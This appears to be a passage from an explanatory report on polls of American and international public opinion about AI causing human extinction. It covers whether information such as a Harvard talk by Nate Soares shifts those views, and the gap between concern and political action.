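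However, distrust of the companies does not make most people dismiss their warnings. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the Politico poll, says about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed their technology could destroy humanity, while only 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy.

Many Americans evidently think God may well end the world but are not troubled by it, while few feel that way about AI. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 62% thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the figures were almost equal, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned.

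Together, the answers show that most Americans see human extinction from AI as a real possibility, but not that they have estimated how likely it is. The strongest answers are the best evidence of firm belief. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, though even some of these people may have been expressing anger more than making a forecast.

### Whether information changes people's views

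If people hold these opinions loosely, new information should be able to change them. The clearest attempt to measure this is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, whose audience, as mentioned earlier, started with high estimates. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then spent 35 minutes drawing out Soares's arguments and raising objections, and the audience asked questions afterward. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

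They chose among seven ranges of probability for human extinction or a similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. However, 54 people did not change their answer at all, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. People who knew little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates:

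| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates after only one evening. The experts' average fell because of only two people, so the drop is weak evidence that knowledge makes people calmer.

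This study shows that some interested people will change their answers after hearing the case, but it cannot show how the public would respond. The 89 participants were self-selected, and half of the audience did not complete both surveys. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously. Soares gave the talk and was one of the study's two authors.

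Before the event, 93% of the 89 people surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 96% agreed afterwards. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Agreeing involves no trade-off, because respondents don't have to put AI ahead of anything else.

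September 2026 provided a cruder test with a far larger audience. The researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed the news about the slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but with 1,277 respondents that difference could be due to chance.

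Other polls also barely changed. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, 53% did. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts that share at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in October. None of these questions was about extinction, so estimates of that risk could have risen while general attitudes stayed the same. But it seems that headlines change people's views much less than an hour of argument does, or that most people open to the warnings had already accepted them.

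Polls disagree about whether people who use AI are more worried about it. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 71% of people who used generative AI every day considered AI just the latest in a long line of useful technologies, compared with 35% of people who never used it, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). Neither poll shows that using AI changes people's views, and age may explain the 2023 result, because young adults probably used AI more and were also more than twice as likely as people over 65 to worry about human extinction from any cause.

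### Evidence from other countries

Pollsters have asked about AI and extinction far less often outside the United States and Britain. The Existential Risk Observatory found that about 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction, close to the British figure. Members of the German public in Brauner and colleagues' study thought it more likely than not that AI would escape human control, but leaned towards thinking it would not destroy humanity.

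Data on attitudes to AI regulation are available for more countries. According to Axios, a KPMG study published in 2023 found that 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary. The share who were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, compared with 49% in the United States and 47% in Japan. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but trusts the government to handle it might show little concern in a poll, so low concern in China would not necessarily mean that people there doubt the danger. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their government.

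The best international evidence on priorities comes from a 2025 Gallup survey, which asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem in their own words. Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek report on the survey, says that an average of 23% named the economy, more than twice as many as named work, politics or security, the next most common answers. AI was not among the four most common answers. In low-income countries, 38% named economic problems, including food and shelter, compared with 21% in high-income ones. A Nigerian who cannot afford food has even more reason than Maria to name a problem other than AI.

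### Whether the gap lies in belief or action

Polls suggest that many Americans accept that AI could be catastrophic. Only 25% told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all about AI threatening human survival. Polls differ on whether most Americans think extinction is likely. Among voters polled by The Argument, 27% thought so, while 53% of Americans polled by YouGov in 2025 said it was at least somewhat likely. People who think a disaster is unlikely may still want protection from it.

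Americans also support action on AI when pollsters propose it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked about the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Support was lower in the Politico poll, which offered a starker choice, with 48% for a pause and 31% against. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The measures in these questions would mostly burden the companies, so nobody knows how many people would still support them if they had to pay higher taxes or give up a chatbot they liked.

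The largest gap is between supporting action and giving it priority. In The Argument's figures, even voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to put AI in their top two priorities. Jain and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives, and they fear that only a crisis will change this. Opposition to data centres fits their view, since local problems can mobilise people who would not change their vote over extinction. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and in Quinnipiac's March poll people who opposed local data centres mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise.

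People who use AI while fearing it aren't necessarily indifferent to the danger, since one person who stops using a chatbot makes practically no difference to whether a company builds a superintelligence. SmarterArticles points out that in the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, although just over half of all respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. AI can also be good for someone personally and bad for society. In the ABC poll, 50% thought it was good for them personally and 57% thought it was bad for society.

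Voting could make more of a difference, but only if voters can tell which candidates would reduce the risk. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so someone who considered extinction the most important issue could reasonably have chosen a candidate based on the economy. Theusch expressed the same difficulty when he said he could do nothing to control AI.
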